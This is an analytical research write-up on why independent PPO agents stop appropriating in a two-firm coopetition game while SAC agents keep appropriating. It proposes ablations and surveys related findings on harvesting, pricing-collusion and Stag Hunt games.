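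A sweep of the entropy coefficient covers a wide enough range if agents trained with the highest value act almost at random. Lowering the coefficient to zero during training lets agents explore early without forcing them to keep appropriating by accident.

Varying the starting value of *p* would help to separate a lack of exploration from a pressure toward zero. Agents that start near *p* = 0.9 get plenty of experience with heavy appropriation. If they stay high and earn more than agents that remain at zero, the agents at zero missed a better option. If they also fall to zero, a lack of early experience with appropriation can't explain their fall.

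Four settings of the game would be enough for a first test: the original (η = 0.50, β = 0.30), one that rewards appropriation more strongly (0.60, 0.30), one with both parameters at their lowest, where IPPO may have appropriated (0.20, 0.30), and one where zero appropriation is the best choice under the formula (0.20, 0.90). The last setting checks the method, since agents that appropriate heavily there should earn less.

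The researchers should choose the five best configurations by the agents' average reward rather than by *p*, because selecting for high *p* would favour agents that appropriate whether or not doing so increases their reward. They should then retrain these five and the default with 30 new seeds each, and report the number of runs that ended at zero, the rewards, and *p* with the randomness on and off. They should also log the mean and spread of each action's curve before clipping.

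The test of constant levels of appropriation would show separately whether taking pays. Together, the results could point to four different conclusions:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| A higher entropy coefficient alone frees most runs, and they earn more | An artefact of the entropy setting |
| Other changes, such as scaled actions or a Beta distribution, free most runs, and they earn more | An artefact of other settings |
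| Constant appropriation pays, but almost no configuration learns it | Strong evidence that the collapse is structural for IPPO in this game |
| Agents that appropriate earn less than agents that don't | Zero was a good strategy, so there is no failure to explain |

A broad random search can put an upper bound on the share of configurations that avoid collapse, though it can't prove that none do. If 50 randomly chosen configurations all collapsed, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of configurations in the tested range avoid it. Four hand-picked values of one hyperparameter don't support such an estimate.

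The search would take 600 training runs and the retraining 720. The total of 1,320 is fewer than the 1,500 in Pant and Yu's original grid. Their main study cost $10,500 and produced 25,708 training files. If each file represents one run, each run cost about 41 cents, and the sweep would cost around $540.

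## Why might SAC find appropriation where PPO does not?

An entropy sweep changes one setting of PPO, but SAC also differs from PPO in how it stores data, estimates returns and produces actions. Any of these differences could keep SAC agents from settling on zero appropriation, and some of them are unrelated to learning off-policy.

### One SAC update

*Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) sets out the standard algorithm in roughly this order:

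1. The agent plays some warm-up rounds to start filling its replay buffer. Many implementations choose these actions uniformly from the whole allowed range.
2. It plays a round with its current policy and stores the situation *s*, the action *a*, the reward *r* and the next situation *s′*.
3. It draws a random minibatch of stored rounds and computes a target for each one: y = r + γ [min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)) − α ln π(a′|s′)].
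4. It adjusts two critics, Q₁ and Q₂, so that their estimates for the stored action move toward y.
5. It adjusts the policy to raise the average of Q(s, a) − α ln π(a|s), using stored situations but new actions from the current policy.
6. It adjusts the *temperature* α, which does the same job as PPO's entropy coefficient.

In step 3, γ is the discount factor and a′ is a new action drawn from the current policy. The critics in that formula are older copies of the ones in step 4, which keeps the target from shifting too quickly. The average of −ln π is the policy's entropy. The target is called a "soft" value because it counts future randomness as part of the return.

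SAC's soft target probably does little by itself to prevent a collapse, because its bonus for future randomness is about the same whether or not Samsung takes in the current round.

### Estimating the value of each action

The difference between the critics could matter more. PPO's critic estimates the return from a situation, while SAC's critics estimate the return from each action in that situation. Step 5 updates the policy to increase the estimated return.

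Suppose Samsung's recent values of *p* all lie between 0 and 0.04. At η = 0.50 and β = 0.30, the printed formula makes full appropriation worth about 13 units when both firms invest near their equilibrium levels. The payoffs from Samsung's highest and lowest recent values of *p* therefore differ by only about half a unit, which PPO would struggle to detect in a noisy batch. SAC's critics may have learned from older rounds with larger values of *p* that payoff rises with *p*. The policy can then raise *p* even though no recent round shows a large gain.

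This works less well if small amounts of appropriation lower the agent's payoff, as they would with a capture exponent of 5. The policy step uses the slope at the actions the current policy produces. A narrow policy near zero would therefore move toward zero, but a policy spread over the whole range would move toward higher *p*, because the steep gains at high *p* outweigh the losses at low *p*.

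SAC trains two critics because a policy trained to maximise a critic's estimates tends to choose actions whose value the critic has overestimated. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this maximisation bias. Using the lower of the two estimates reduces the bias and could stop an agent from settling on zero because of one chance overestimate.

However, using the lower estimate can also penalise actions that the agent rarely tries. Suppose the critics value high appropriation at 90 and 110, and zero appropriation at 98 and 99. The average favours high appropriation, but the lower estimate favours zero appropriation. Implementations differ in which of these they use to update the policy. The version in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the average, so it would favour high appropriation here. Twin critics are therefore unlikely to explain ISAC's behaviour.

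### What the replay buffer preserves

A replay buffer keeps a record of appropriation after the agent has stopped trying it. Coopetition-Gym's troubleshooting page gives SAC's default buffer size as a million rounds, and runs in Pant and Yu's main study lasted a million steps. With those settings, an agent would never discard a round.

If an agent stopped appropriating after 50,000 rounds, those early rounds would still make up 5% of the buffer at the end of the run. A minibatch of 256 rounds would include about 13 of them. A PPO agent that stopped at the same point would have none of those rounds left to train on.

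*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), which introduced automatic temperature tuning, presents replay, the reuse of past experience, as a way to learn from fewer rounds. Replay was not designed to help agents find appropriation.

### What stale data costs

Stored rewards go out of date when a partner changes its behaviour, as in the taking game in the introduction. SAC draws a new action for itself in step 3, but the stored reward still reflects the partner's old behaviour.

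Suppose Samsung invests 34 units throughout training, while Sony invests 5 at first and 35 later. The table shows Samsung's approximate reward at η = 0.50 and β = 0.30, relative to taking nothing in the later stage:

| | Sony invests 5 (early) | Sony invests 35 (later) |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung sets *p* = 0 | −22 | 0 |
| Samsung sets *p* = 1 | −17 | +13 |

Taking is better in both stages. But suppose Samsung took in 80 of 100 early rounds and only 20 of 100 later ones. Over the whole buffer, taking would average −11 and leaving −4.4, so a critic that could not distinguish the stages would estimate that taking is almost 7 units worse than leaving.

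The error can also go the other way, so stale data could help to sustain appropriation among ISAC's agents. Under the printed formula, Samsung earns more when Sony appropriates. If both firms appropriated heavily at first and less later, Samsung's old high-*p* rounds would come from a time when Sony's appropriation was also raising Samsung's reward. The buffer would then exaggerate the benefit of Samsung's own appropriation. However, Pant and Yu don't report how either firm's behaviour changed during training.

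There are several remedies:

- **A shorter buffer** discards old rounds sooner, but it also discards the record of abandoned actions.
- **Importance weighting** gives more weight to rounds that are likely under the partner's current policy. In the taking game, B's probability of taking rises from 10% to 90%. An early round in which B took would get a weight of 9, and one in which B left the pool alone would get a weight of 1/9. The weighted average for A's leaving is then 3.3, its correct later value. But the agent has to know its partner's policies, which an independent learner does not, and large weights make the estimates noisy.
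- **A label for each round**, such as the time when it was played, lets the critic distinguish early rounds from later ones.
- **A centralised critic** takes both agents' actions as inputs. The reward for a given pair of actions stays the same when a partner changes how often it chooses them.

ISAC's agents may get some of the benefit of labels without special design. In Coopetition-Gym's standard games, they observe everyone's latest actions and the level of trust, which can indicate how the partner is currently behaving.

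### Actions that cover the whole range

SAC draws a number *u* from a bell curve and passes it through the tanh function, which compresses any number into the range from −1 to 1. Rescaled to the range of *p*, this gives

p = (1 + tanh u) / 2

An untrained SAC agent that samples from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 sets *p* to 0.5 on average and explores both high and low values. A PPO agent that clips samples from the same distribution sets *p* to exactly 0 in half of its rounds.

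The difference is much larger for investment, which runs from 0 to 100. Stable-Baselines3's SAC automatically stretches squashed actions over the whole range, while its PPO by default clips draws from an unscaled bell curve. At the start of training, the same game would then look very different to the two algorithms:

| At the start of training | PPO, clipped and unscaled | SAC, squashed and rescaled |
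|---|---|---|
| Average investment per firm | 0.4 | 50 |
| Average joint value | 0.17 | about 43 |
| Samsung's gain from raising *p* from 0 to 1 | 0.06 | about 16 |

SAC agents would have something to appropriate from the first round, before differences in replay or temperature had any effect. This is probably the simplest explanation for why only ISAC learned to appropriate, but it depends on how Pant and Yu's IPPO handled actions.

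Squashing doesn't completely remove the dead zone near zero, because tanh flattens out. A change in *u* affects *p* about 100 times less at *u* = −3 than at *u* = 0. But as the bell curve moves far below zero, the values of *p* bunch together and their entropy falls, so the entropy bonus pushes the mean back up. If the mean moves from 0 to −3 with a standard deviation of 1, the entropy of *p* falls from about −0.02 to −3.9. (The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative, and an even spread from 0 to 1 has an entropy of zero.) For a clipped bell curve, standard PPO computes an entropy of 1.42 at both means, so the bonus doesn't push the mean back up.

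### A temperature that rises when randomness falls

The loss that SAC uses to adjust its temperature, as given in *Reinforcement Learning*, is

J(α) = E[−α (ln π(a|s) + H̄)]

where H̄ is a target entropy. The slope of this loss is the policy's current entropy minus the target. If entropy is below the target, lowering the loss raises α, and the bonus grows until the policy becomes more random. If entropy is above the target, α falls.

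*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* introduced this rule because SAC with a fixed temperature could be very sensitive to the value chosen. The rule also adapts to the size of the rewards, which a fixed coefficient doesn't. Suppose an agent wrongly estimated that full appropriation would lower its return by 13 units. To keep its average *p* at about 0.07, it would need a temperature of about 0.9, which SAC could reach automatically. That is more than four times the highest coefficient in Pant and Yu's PPO sweep.

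Automatic tuning may also explain why ISAC never ended at exactly zero. A common default entropy target is minus the number of actions, which is −2 for an agent that chooses *c* and *p*, both scaled from −1 to 1. If the two actions contribute equally to the entropy, the lowest average *p* that meets the target is about 0.07. Even if investment were as random as possible, average *p* would have to be at least 0.01.

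At η = 0.20 and low β, ISAC's average was about 0.06, close to what we would expect from agents that had moved as near to zero as their entropy target allowed. If Pant and Yu used the default target and measured *p* from sampled actions, ISAC may not have found profitable appropriation at that setting. Its average of 0.42 at η = 0.40 and β = 0.30 is far above the minimum, so the entropy target can't explain that result by itself.

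### Is "off-policy" the cause?

Pant and Yu chose IPPO and ISAC to represent on-policy and off-policy independent learners. With common default settings, the two differ in at least five ways:

| | IPPO | ISAC |
|---|---|---|
| Data for each update | Latest batch | Random sample from the replay buffer |
| Critics | One, for situations | Two, for actions in situations |
| Actions | Clipped bell curve | Squashed bell curve |
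| Weight on entropy | Fixed | Tuned automatically |
| Gradient steps in a million rounds | About 156,000 | About a million |

The term "off-policy" refers only to the first row. The last row assumes the PPO settings in Coopetition-Gym's example and one SAC update per round. Replay makes the extra updates easier, but a researcher could change the number of updates independently of replay.

Pant and Yu's one-dimensional games, in which agents choose only how much to invest, give some evidence about which differences matter. The table shows average returns per episode, for agents whose rewards include part of their partners' payoffs:

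| Algorithm | Interdependence | Trust | Collective action | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISAC | 65,364 | 65,496 | 1,272,300 | 122,285 |
| MAPPO | 37,480 | 28,990 | 89,460 | 62,120 |
| Independent REINFORCE | 30,938 | 41,160 | 198,620 | 75,890 |
| Random actions | 17,595 | 32,418 | 56,780 | 42,680 |
| IA2C | 14,644 | 18,210 | 245,515 | 48,910 |
| Self-play PPO | 13,674 | 17,510 | no figure | 28,840 |
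| IPPO | 13,489 | no figure | 38,490 | 31,450 |

REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient method and has no critic. IA2C trains each agent with A2C, which is similar to PPO but doesn't clip its updates. Self-play PPO trains one policy against itself. Every learner in the table except ISAC is on-policy.

IPPO did worse than random actions in all three groups with a reported figure, so its problems are not limited to two-dimensional actions. REINFORCE beat random actions in all four groups, so on-policy learning does not always perform this poorly. MAPPO, which uses PPO's update with a centralised critic, beat random actions in three.

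REINFORCE may not have learned much, though. In the trust games, it has the same average and standard deviation as LOLA, a more complex algorithm that accounts for how its partner will learn. In the interdependence games, their averages differ by only 12. Perhaps both stayed close to their starting policies. A policy that invests moderately and consistently could beat random actions without learning anything, since a constant investment of half the endowment beat every learner in Coopetition-Gym's earlier evaluation.

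The group averages also hide differences between games. About 87% of ISAC's total in the collective-action games comes from one game, which models the Apache software project. REINFORCE's lead over random actions in that group may therefore depend mostly on Apache. A comparison within each game would be stronger evidence.

Off-policy learning may still help. In the reciprocity games, the five actor-critic algorithms that Pant and Yu list as using replay buffers all earned more than the five on-policy algorithms in the table. But the algorithms also differ in other ways, so the results don't show whether replay caused this.

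### A shared library with different defaults

The software that ran each algorithm is another clue. In an appendix on data integrity, Pant and Yu report that ISAC, IPPO, IA2C and self-play PPO ran through Stable-Baselines3, while REINFORCE and MAPPO used the project's own training code. Another appendix lists ISAC among the algorithms in the project's own code, so it is unclear which software ran ISAC.

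Stable-Baselines3 is designed for single-agent learning and doesn't directly support several agents, according to the *Stable-Baselines3 Tutorial* for PettingZoo, a library of multi-agent games. Pant and Yu would therefore have needed extra code to connect it to their games. If ISAC used the same code and did well, a general fault in that code probably doesn't explain IPPO's low scores.

A problem that affects only some of Stable-Baselines3's algorithms could still explain the difference. By default, the library's PPO and A2C sample actions from an unscaled Gaussian and clip them to the allowed range, while its SAC squashes its samples and rescales them to that range. This is consistent with the results in the interdependence and trust games, where the library's on-policy learners all scored below random actions and ISAC did very well. IA2C's better results in other games don't rule out a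 scaling problem, because A2C doesn't clip its policy updates as PPO does, so its agents could have moved away from zero investment faster.

If unscaled actions kept IPPO near the bottom of its range, it would invest almost nothing in the one-dimensional games, which would look like selfishness. In the two-dimensional game, the same fault would look like restraint, because an agent whose *p* stays at the bottom takes nothing from its partner.

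PPO's update or settings may have contributed, as well as the library. Pant and Yu compared each algorithm's return with and without partners' payoffs in its reward. The median difference, as a share of the return with those payoffs included, was less than 20% for IPPO, IA2C, self-play PPO and MAPPO, and between 34% and 53% for twelve other algorithms. MAPPO resembled the other three even though it ran in the project's own code, which suggests that the library does not fully explain the result.

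### What Stage B can rule out

In Stage B, MADDPG's *p*\* was within two standard deviations of ISAC's, although MADDPG has a single critic for each agent and no entropy bonus. If the two really behaved alike, appropriation requires neither twin critics nor automatic temperature tuning.

ISAC's and MADDPG's agents took similar amounts, which is also weak evidence that stale data did not strongly affect how much ISAC's agents took. MADDPG's centralised critic takes both agents' actions as inputs, which should reduce the effect of stale data. If that effect were strong, MADDPG's agents should have taken a noticeably different amount.

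But MADDPG usually explores by adding noise to its actions. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, clipped at zero, would produce an average *p* of 0.04 even if the policy always output zero. Without the actual averages, the matching values for MADDPG and ISAC could both be small, caused by noise in MADDPG and the entropy target in ISAC.

MADDPG and MASAC both use replay, so Stage B can't show whether replay is necessary.

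### Changing one part at a time

An *ablation* removes or replaces one part of a system to see what changes. Pant and Yu used this approach to investigate why MADDPG and two related algorithms produced undefined values in the Apache game. They varied the algorithm, the reward type and the critic's learning rate over 135 runs. Every run failed at step 120, just after the first update from the replay buffer. This ruled out the learning rate and the reward type as causes of the early failure. The same approach would work for IPPO's collapse, with these nine modified versions of the two algorithms:

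| Version | Part tested |
|---|---|
| IPPO with rescaled actions | Range of actions explored at the start |
| IPPO with rescaled and squashed actions | Shape of the action distribution |
| IPPO with an automatically tuned entropy coefficient | Adaptive temperature |
| IPPO with squashing and automatic tuning | The two together |
| ISAC with a 2,048-round buffer | Memory of abandoned actions |
| ISAC with a clipped, unscaled bell curve | Squashing and range |
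| ISAC with a fixed temperature of 0.01 | Adaptive temperature |
| ISAC with one critic | Twin critics |
| ISAC without random warm-up actions | Early experience of high *p* |

Most of these changes need little new code. In BenchMARL, IPPO can use either squashed or ordinary Gaussian distributions, and ISAC has settings for the number of critics, the target entropy, a fixed temperature and squashing. IPPO also leaves advantages unnormalised, so an entropy coefficient of 0.01 would apply to rewards on the same scale in both algorithms.

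The fourth version is important because the parts may work only together. Automatic tuning pushes the mean of the bell curve back up only if the actions are squashed.

The short buffer is the most direct test of the off-policy explanation. It would hold about 51 episodes of 40 rounds, the same amount of data as one PPO batch in Coopetition-Gym's example. SAC would still learn the value of each action, but the buffer would soon discard early examples of appropriation. If the agents kept appropriating, long-term replay could not be the reason. If their appropriation fell to zero while that of agents with the full buffer did not, long-term replay would be a strong candidate.

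The researchers should compare *p* with randomness both on and off, because ISAC's entropy target keeps the average *p* above zero. They should also count values below a small threshold, such as 0.01, as zero, since squashed policies almost never produce an exact zero. Returns would show whether the agents that appropriated had learned something useful.

Two settings would be enough to start. The printed formula rewards taking at the first, η = 0.50 and β = 0.30, but not at the second, η = 0.20 and β = 0.90. Running each version 30 times at each setting, including the original IPPO and ISAC, would take 660 runs. These would cost about $270 at the main study's average cost per run, close to the $250 Pant and Yu spent on their Apache ablation.

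## Do on-policy and off-policy learners differ in the same way in other social dilemmas?

No, in most of the other games researchers have tested, PPO agents that care only about their own rewards take too much. The clearest case of agents overlooking a profitable way to take from each other involves Q-learning, an off-policy method. Results also differ between studies of similar games, so whether a learner is on-policy is a poor predictor of whether it will exploit its partners.

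### Harvesting games

In 2017, Leibo and colleagues trained independent deep Q-networks (DQN) in the apple-collecting game Gathering. A DQN agent trains a neural network on a replay buffer to estimate the return from each action, and usually chooses the action with the highest estimate. When apples were plentiful, the agents mostly collected them peacefully, but as apples became scarcer, they fired their beams at each other more often. Aiming and firing take time away from collecting, so knocking out a rival is worthwhile mainly when both agents want the same few apples. These off-policy agents therefore exploited more when exploitation brought more reward, as ISAC's agents did when η rose. Leibo and colleagues did not test an on-policy learner for comparison.

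Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, trained IPPO agents in nine social dilemmas set in small grid worlds. In the Commons Harvest games, apples regrow faster when other apples remain nearby, and an agent that takes the last apple in a patch can destroy the patch for good. In Clean Up, apples grow only if agents keep a river clean. Guo and colleagues varied how much each agent's reward depended on what the others earned. These are the average returns in five of the games:

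| Game | Own rewards only | Others' rewards count half | Others' rewards count fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 283 | 420 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 311 | 338 |
| Coins | 39 | 162 | 164 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,780 | 970 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 299 | 505 |

When trained only on their own rewards, IPPO's agents earned about a sixth as much in Harvest: Open as they did when others' rewards counted fully. They over-harvested, which hurt the group, but each agent may still have been responding sensibly to the others. To check this, Guo and colleagues mixed agents trained on common rewards with agents trained on their individual rewards. In Harvest, an agent earned more by over-harvesting if some of the others did, but more by holding back if all the others held back. Both behaviours can therefore persist once agents have learned them, and IPPO's agents learned the one that was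 worse for the group.

Clean Up is an even clearer example, because apples grow only when at least three agents clean. If nobody else cleans, an agent that starts cleaning gains nothing. The zero in the table therefore doesn't show that any single agent overlooked a better option.

The middle column of the table is the best comparison for the Samsung-Sony game, where each firm's reward includes more than half of its partner's payoff. IPPO's agents took much less in the harvesting games when others' rewards had a similar weight. But restraint in those games leaves more apples for everyone, whereas under the printed formula for the Samsung-Sony game, appropriation raises the two firms' total payoff at most settings. At those settings, giving weight to the partner's payoff gives IPPO's agents no reason to hold back.

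Guo and colleagues also tested VDN, an off-policy method, which earned more than IPPO trained on individual rewards in several games, including Coins and all three versions of Harvest. But VDN trains agents to maximise the team's total reward, so its advantage may have nothing to do with being off-policy.

In a closer comparison, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026, *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*) trained independent PPO and DQN agents in a harvesting game where an agent earned a reward of 1 for each apple it ate. The PPO agents over-harvested and never recovered, even with prolonged training. The DQN agents also over-harvested at first, but gradually learned to leave apples to regrow, as Perolat and colleagues had found in 2017.

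Caftory and colleagues suggest that PPO's data became self-reinforcing. Once every agent over-harvests, new batches contain few examples of what happens when agents hold back, and PPO has already discarded the older batches. Pant and Yu explain the collapse in the Samsung-Sony game similarly, except that here PPO got stuck over-harvesting.

There is little evidence for this explanation. The DQN result comes from a single run, and DQN needed many more training steps than PPO to reach stable behaviour. Caftory and colleagues say that PPO failed across hyperparameter settings, but they don't show the results for each setting. Their main configuration lowered the entropy coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 during training. PPO therefore started with a much larger entropy bonus than Pant and Yu's default, but it still over-harvested.

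The same PPO implementation did learn restraint when Caftory and colleagues replaced the reward for eating apples with a learned one. They trained a reward model to score episodes higher when the group did well, and one version gave agents less reward for eating an apple with no other apples nearby. So PPO could learn to leave apples alone, but it didn't under the original rewards.

### Undercutting in pricing games

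Economists have studied a similar question in pricing games, where two firms repeatedly set prices for similar products. A firm that undercuts its rival takes some of the rival's customers, so keeping prices high is the equivalent of leaving the pool alone. (The firms' restraint is bad for their customers, and economists call it tacit collusion.)

Many of these studies use a market from a 2020 paper by Calvano and colleagues. Each unit costs 1 to make, and firm *i*'s share of customers at price *p*ᵢ is

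q_i = e^((2 − p_i)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p_1)/0.25) + e^((2 − p_2)/0.25) + 1)

The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither firm. In a single round, the Nash equilibrium price is about 1.473, while the firms' joint profit is highest at about 1.925. If each firm had to choose one of these two prices, its profit would be:

| Profits (A, B) | B charges 1.925 | B charges 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
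| A charges 1.925 | 0.337, 0.337 | 0.118, 0.368 |
| A charges 1.473 | 0.368, 0.118 | 0.223, 0.223 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the firms meet repeatedly and can see earlier prices, so they could also learn to punish undercutting.

*Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compares three algorithms in this market and two others. Tabular Q-learning is off-policy like DQN, but it stores an estimated return for every price in every situation instead of using a neural network and a replay buffer. All the agents chose from 15 prices, and Deng and colleagues ran each pairing 20 times.

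They measured collusion by where average profit fell between the Nash level (0) and the joint maximum (1):

| Market | Tabular Q-learning | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues' market | about 0.6 | about 0.1 | about 0 |
| Identical products, lowest price wins | about 0.5 | about 0.3 | about 0 |
| The same, with limited production capacity | about 0.5 | about 0.3 | about 0.34 |

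In the first two markets, PPO agents competed away nearly all the extra profit, so PPO had no general difficulty learning to take from a rival. The tabular Q-learners competed the least.

Off-policy methods can also differ substantially from each other. In Calvano and colleagues' market, the gap between tabular Q-learning and DQN is about five times the gap between DQN and PPO. Training length may explain part of the larger gap, since the tabular agents trained for a million rounds and the DQN and PPO agents for 100,000.

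Deng and colleagues attribute some of the differences to DQN's replay buffer, which they use to explain opposite effects. They argue that random sampling from the buffer makes it harder for DQN than for tabular Q-learning to settle on high prices, and that reliance on old experience makes DQN more likely than PPO to keep prices high. Both explanations could be true, but Deng and colleagues didn't test DQN with a smaller buffer or without one.

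When PPO was paired with DQN, the on-policy agent exploited its off-policy partner. The two trained in parallel markets, and their latest policies were regularly copied between the markets. In the market where PPO was learning, PPO charged close to the Nash price while DQN moved toward the collusive price. PPO's profit approached the level each firm would earn from full collusion, and DQN's fell to near the Nash level.

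Other studies disagree about PPO. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) found that both PPO and DQN could charge prices above the competitive level, even when agents had less information about their rivals' prices. *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared tabular Q-learning, DQN, PPO and SAC in the same three kinds of market as Deng and colleagues. In the market where the lowest price wins, only one variant of PPO ever reached competitive prices, and it also sometimes colluded. In the market with limited capacity, all the deep-learning methods colluded. PPO's tendency to undercut therefore depends on details of the market and the implementation.

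### Q-learners that never try the better price

Undercutting might provoke a costly price war, so high prices don't necessarily mean that agents have missed a profitable way to undercut. Calvano and colleagues forced one of their trained Q-learners to cut its price for one round. Its rival cut its price too, and then both prices rose again. They interpreted this as punishment.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) tested that interpretation on 1,024 pairs of tabular Q-learners. The agents' prices ended up about two-thirds of the way from the Nash price to the collusive price. As in Calvano and colleagues' study, a one-round price cut usually provoked a lower price from the rival, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

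They then switched off learning and calculated the best possible reply to each agent. The calculation is exact because a trained agent's next price depends only on the two previous prices, which gives 225 possible situations with 15 prices per firm. The best reply could keep undercutting for as long as that was profitable, and it raised profit by 17.5% on average. In 1,023 of the 1,024 pairs, at least one agent could have earned more by changing its policy.

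The supposed punishment also didn't depend on whether an agent had undercut. When the researchers forced an agent to raise its price to the collusive level, its rival still cut its price in 960 pairs. When they paired trained agents from different runs, prices fell to about 13% of the way from the Nash level to the collusive level. The agents had learned habits that kept prices high with one particular partner but didn't make undercutting unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that collusion survived because the agents never tried the profitable deviation.

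A tabular Q-learner can get stuck in this way because it updates the estimate for a price only when it charges that price. In this market, its table has 225 × 15 = 3,375 estimates. Early on, it tries many prices at random while its rival also behaves erratically. The random choices then become rarer and eventually stop. If undercutting has a low estimate by then, the agent stops undercutting and the estimate never changes, even if its rival's later policy would make undercutting profitable.

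*Learning to Charge More* (2025) analyses the same problem theoretically. In its model, Q-learning firms settle on a high price because they never learn the value of undercutting. The paper relates this to *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which agents have correct beliefs about what happens when they behave as usual, but may be wrong about what would happen if they did something else. IPPO's zero appropriation may be a similar case if its agents would have earned more by appropriating. They would have learned what zero appropriation earned, but little about what appropriating would have earned.

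A Q-learner's starting estimates can also lead it to cooperate. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learners playing against copies of themselves can move from always defecting to a cooperative policy without random exploration, if their initial estimates are optimistic enough. When defection earns less than an agent expected, the agent lowers its estimate of defection's value, and cooperation can become the higher-valued action. The policy they learn is "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats an action after a good result and switches after a bad one. The paper also reports cooperation in experiments with deep Q-learning.

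SAC agents, which kept appropriating in the Samsung-Sony game, can learn restraint in a pricing game. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) trained pairs of SAC agents that could choose any price within a range. They could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds, whereas Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners needed roughly a million. In 36% of simulations, the agents punished undercutting enough to make a one-round deviation unprofitable. In the others, such a deviation typically gained only hundredths of a percent.

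These small gains suggest that Frick's agents had overlooked little, but one-round tests can miss deviations that are more profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's Q-learners usually passed a similar test, even though a better reply would have raised their profits substantially.

The type of learner seems to matter less when there is no temptation to undercut. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulated an online platform and six sellers that learned to exploit the biases of an AI shopping assistant. The platform could change product rankings and the sellers could change their descriptions, so their methods complemented each other. When both sides learned, consumers lost more than the sum of their losses when only the platform or only the sellers learned. This effect persisted when an actor-critic method or REINFORCE, the simple on-policy method from Pant and Yu's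 benchmark, replaced Q-learning.

### Why exploration can help or hurt cooperation

Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that more exploration reduced cooperation among DQN agents, although it should help if agents settle on a poor policy because they explore too little. They placed 900 agents on a 30-by-30 grid, where each agent played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. Each player received 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 1 + D and the cooperator received −D, where D sets the strength of the dilemma.

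All 900 agents used the same neural network and learned from the same replay buffer. Weng and Lee gradually reduced the randomness of the agents' choices during training, then switched off learning and measured cooperation with a fixed amount of randomness. More random exploration during training led to less cooperation, especially when the payoffs strongly favoured defection.

*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result for independent actor-critic learners. Its Prisoner's Dilemma has two environmental states, and cooperation helps preserve the more prosperous one. With a moderate entropy bonus, mutual defection was no longer stable, and the agents could end up cooperating from any starting point.

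Geng and colleagues derived an equation that explains how exploration can help. Let *z* be the log-odds that an agent cooperates in a given state, G the amount by which cooperation's estimated return exceeds defection's, and τ the entropy coefficient. Then, with time in suitable units,

dz/dt = G − τz

Without an entropy bonus, the agent's preference for an action keeps growing as long as that action looks better. Suppose defection looks one unit better for 100 units of time, after which cooperation looks one unit better. With τ = 0, an agent that began with no preference needs another 100 units of time before it is equally likely to cooperate or defect. With τ = 0.1, it needs only about 7, because the bonus limited how strong its preference for defection became.

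With too much entropy, though, agents act almost at random even when they have learned that cooperation yields more reward, so an intermediate level of exploration worked best.

Both results can hold because the games and the learners differ. In Weng and Lee's game, the payoffs never change, and an agent earns D more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever its neighbour does. Cooperating benefits an agent only if its neighbours respond to it in later rounds, and random actions make such responses harder to detect. In Geng and colleagues' game, cooperation also preserves the prosperous environment. Random cooperation can help keep that environment in place long enough for agents that value the future to benefit.

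Weng and Lee's agents all shared one network, which is probably also part of the problem. As exploration increased, the network's representations of cooperative and defecting behaviour became harder to tell apart, and the gap between the two actions' estimated values shrank. Dividing the agents into ten groups, each with its own network, led to more cooperation. Giving the network information about the stage of training and the amount of exploration also delayed the collapse. Geng and colleagues' agents, by contrast, each had their own policy and value estimates.

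Geng and colleagues assume that value estimates become accurate before the policy changes much, so an agent always has accurate estimates of what each action is worth. Under that assumption, exploration helps by weakening old preferences, not by providing missing evidence about the value of actions. An IPPO agent that has stopped appropriating may lack that evidence, so their analysis doesn't show that more entropy would make it start again.

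### When PPO misses a shared reward

The closest support for Pant and Yu's explanation may come from the Stag Hunt, a game in which nobody exploits anyone. Two players earn the most by hunting a stag together, but either can safely collect plants alone. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) trained IPPO agents in eight versions of this game on a five-by-five grid. Each agent received a reward of 25 for hunting together, a reward of 2 for a plant, and a penalty of 1 for reaching the stag alone.

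In five versions, the agents learned to hunt together at least some of the time. In the other three, they almost always collected plants, even after four million steps. The stag moved at random in all three of these but moved toward the nearest agent in most of the successful versions.

The payoffs alone don't explain this failure. If one agent goes for the stag with probability *q*, the other's expected payoff from doing the same is 25*q* − (1 − *q*), which exceeds the 2 it would get from a plant whenever *q* is above about 12%. Yasir and colleagues attribute the failure to the greater complexity of these versions. Two untrained agents probably seldom reach a randomly moving stag at the same time, so most early attempts at hunting fail. IPPO can therefore settle on a poor option when the better one rarely works early in training. But hunting requires both agents, while an agent in the Samsung-Sony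 game can appropriate without its partner's help.

Malenfant and Richards's *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes another shared reward that PPO agents missed. In its grid world, two agents each have a locked door but share one key. An agent gets a small reward for opening its own door, and both get a larger one if both doors open, so the first agent must drop the key after using it. The other agent can't see this happen, which makes the dropped key a "hidden gift".

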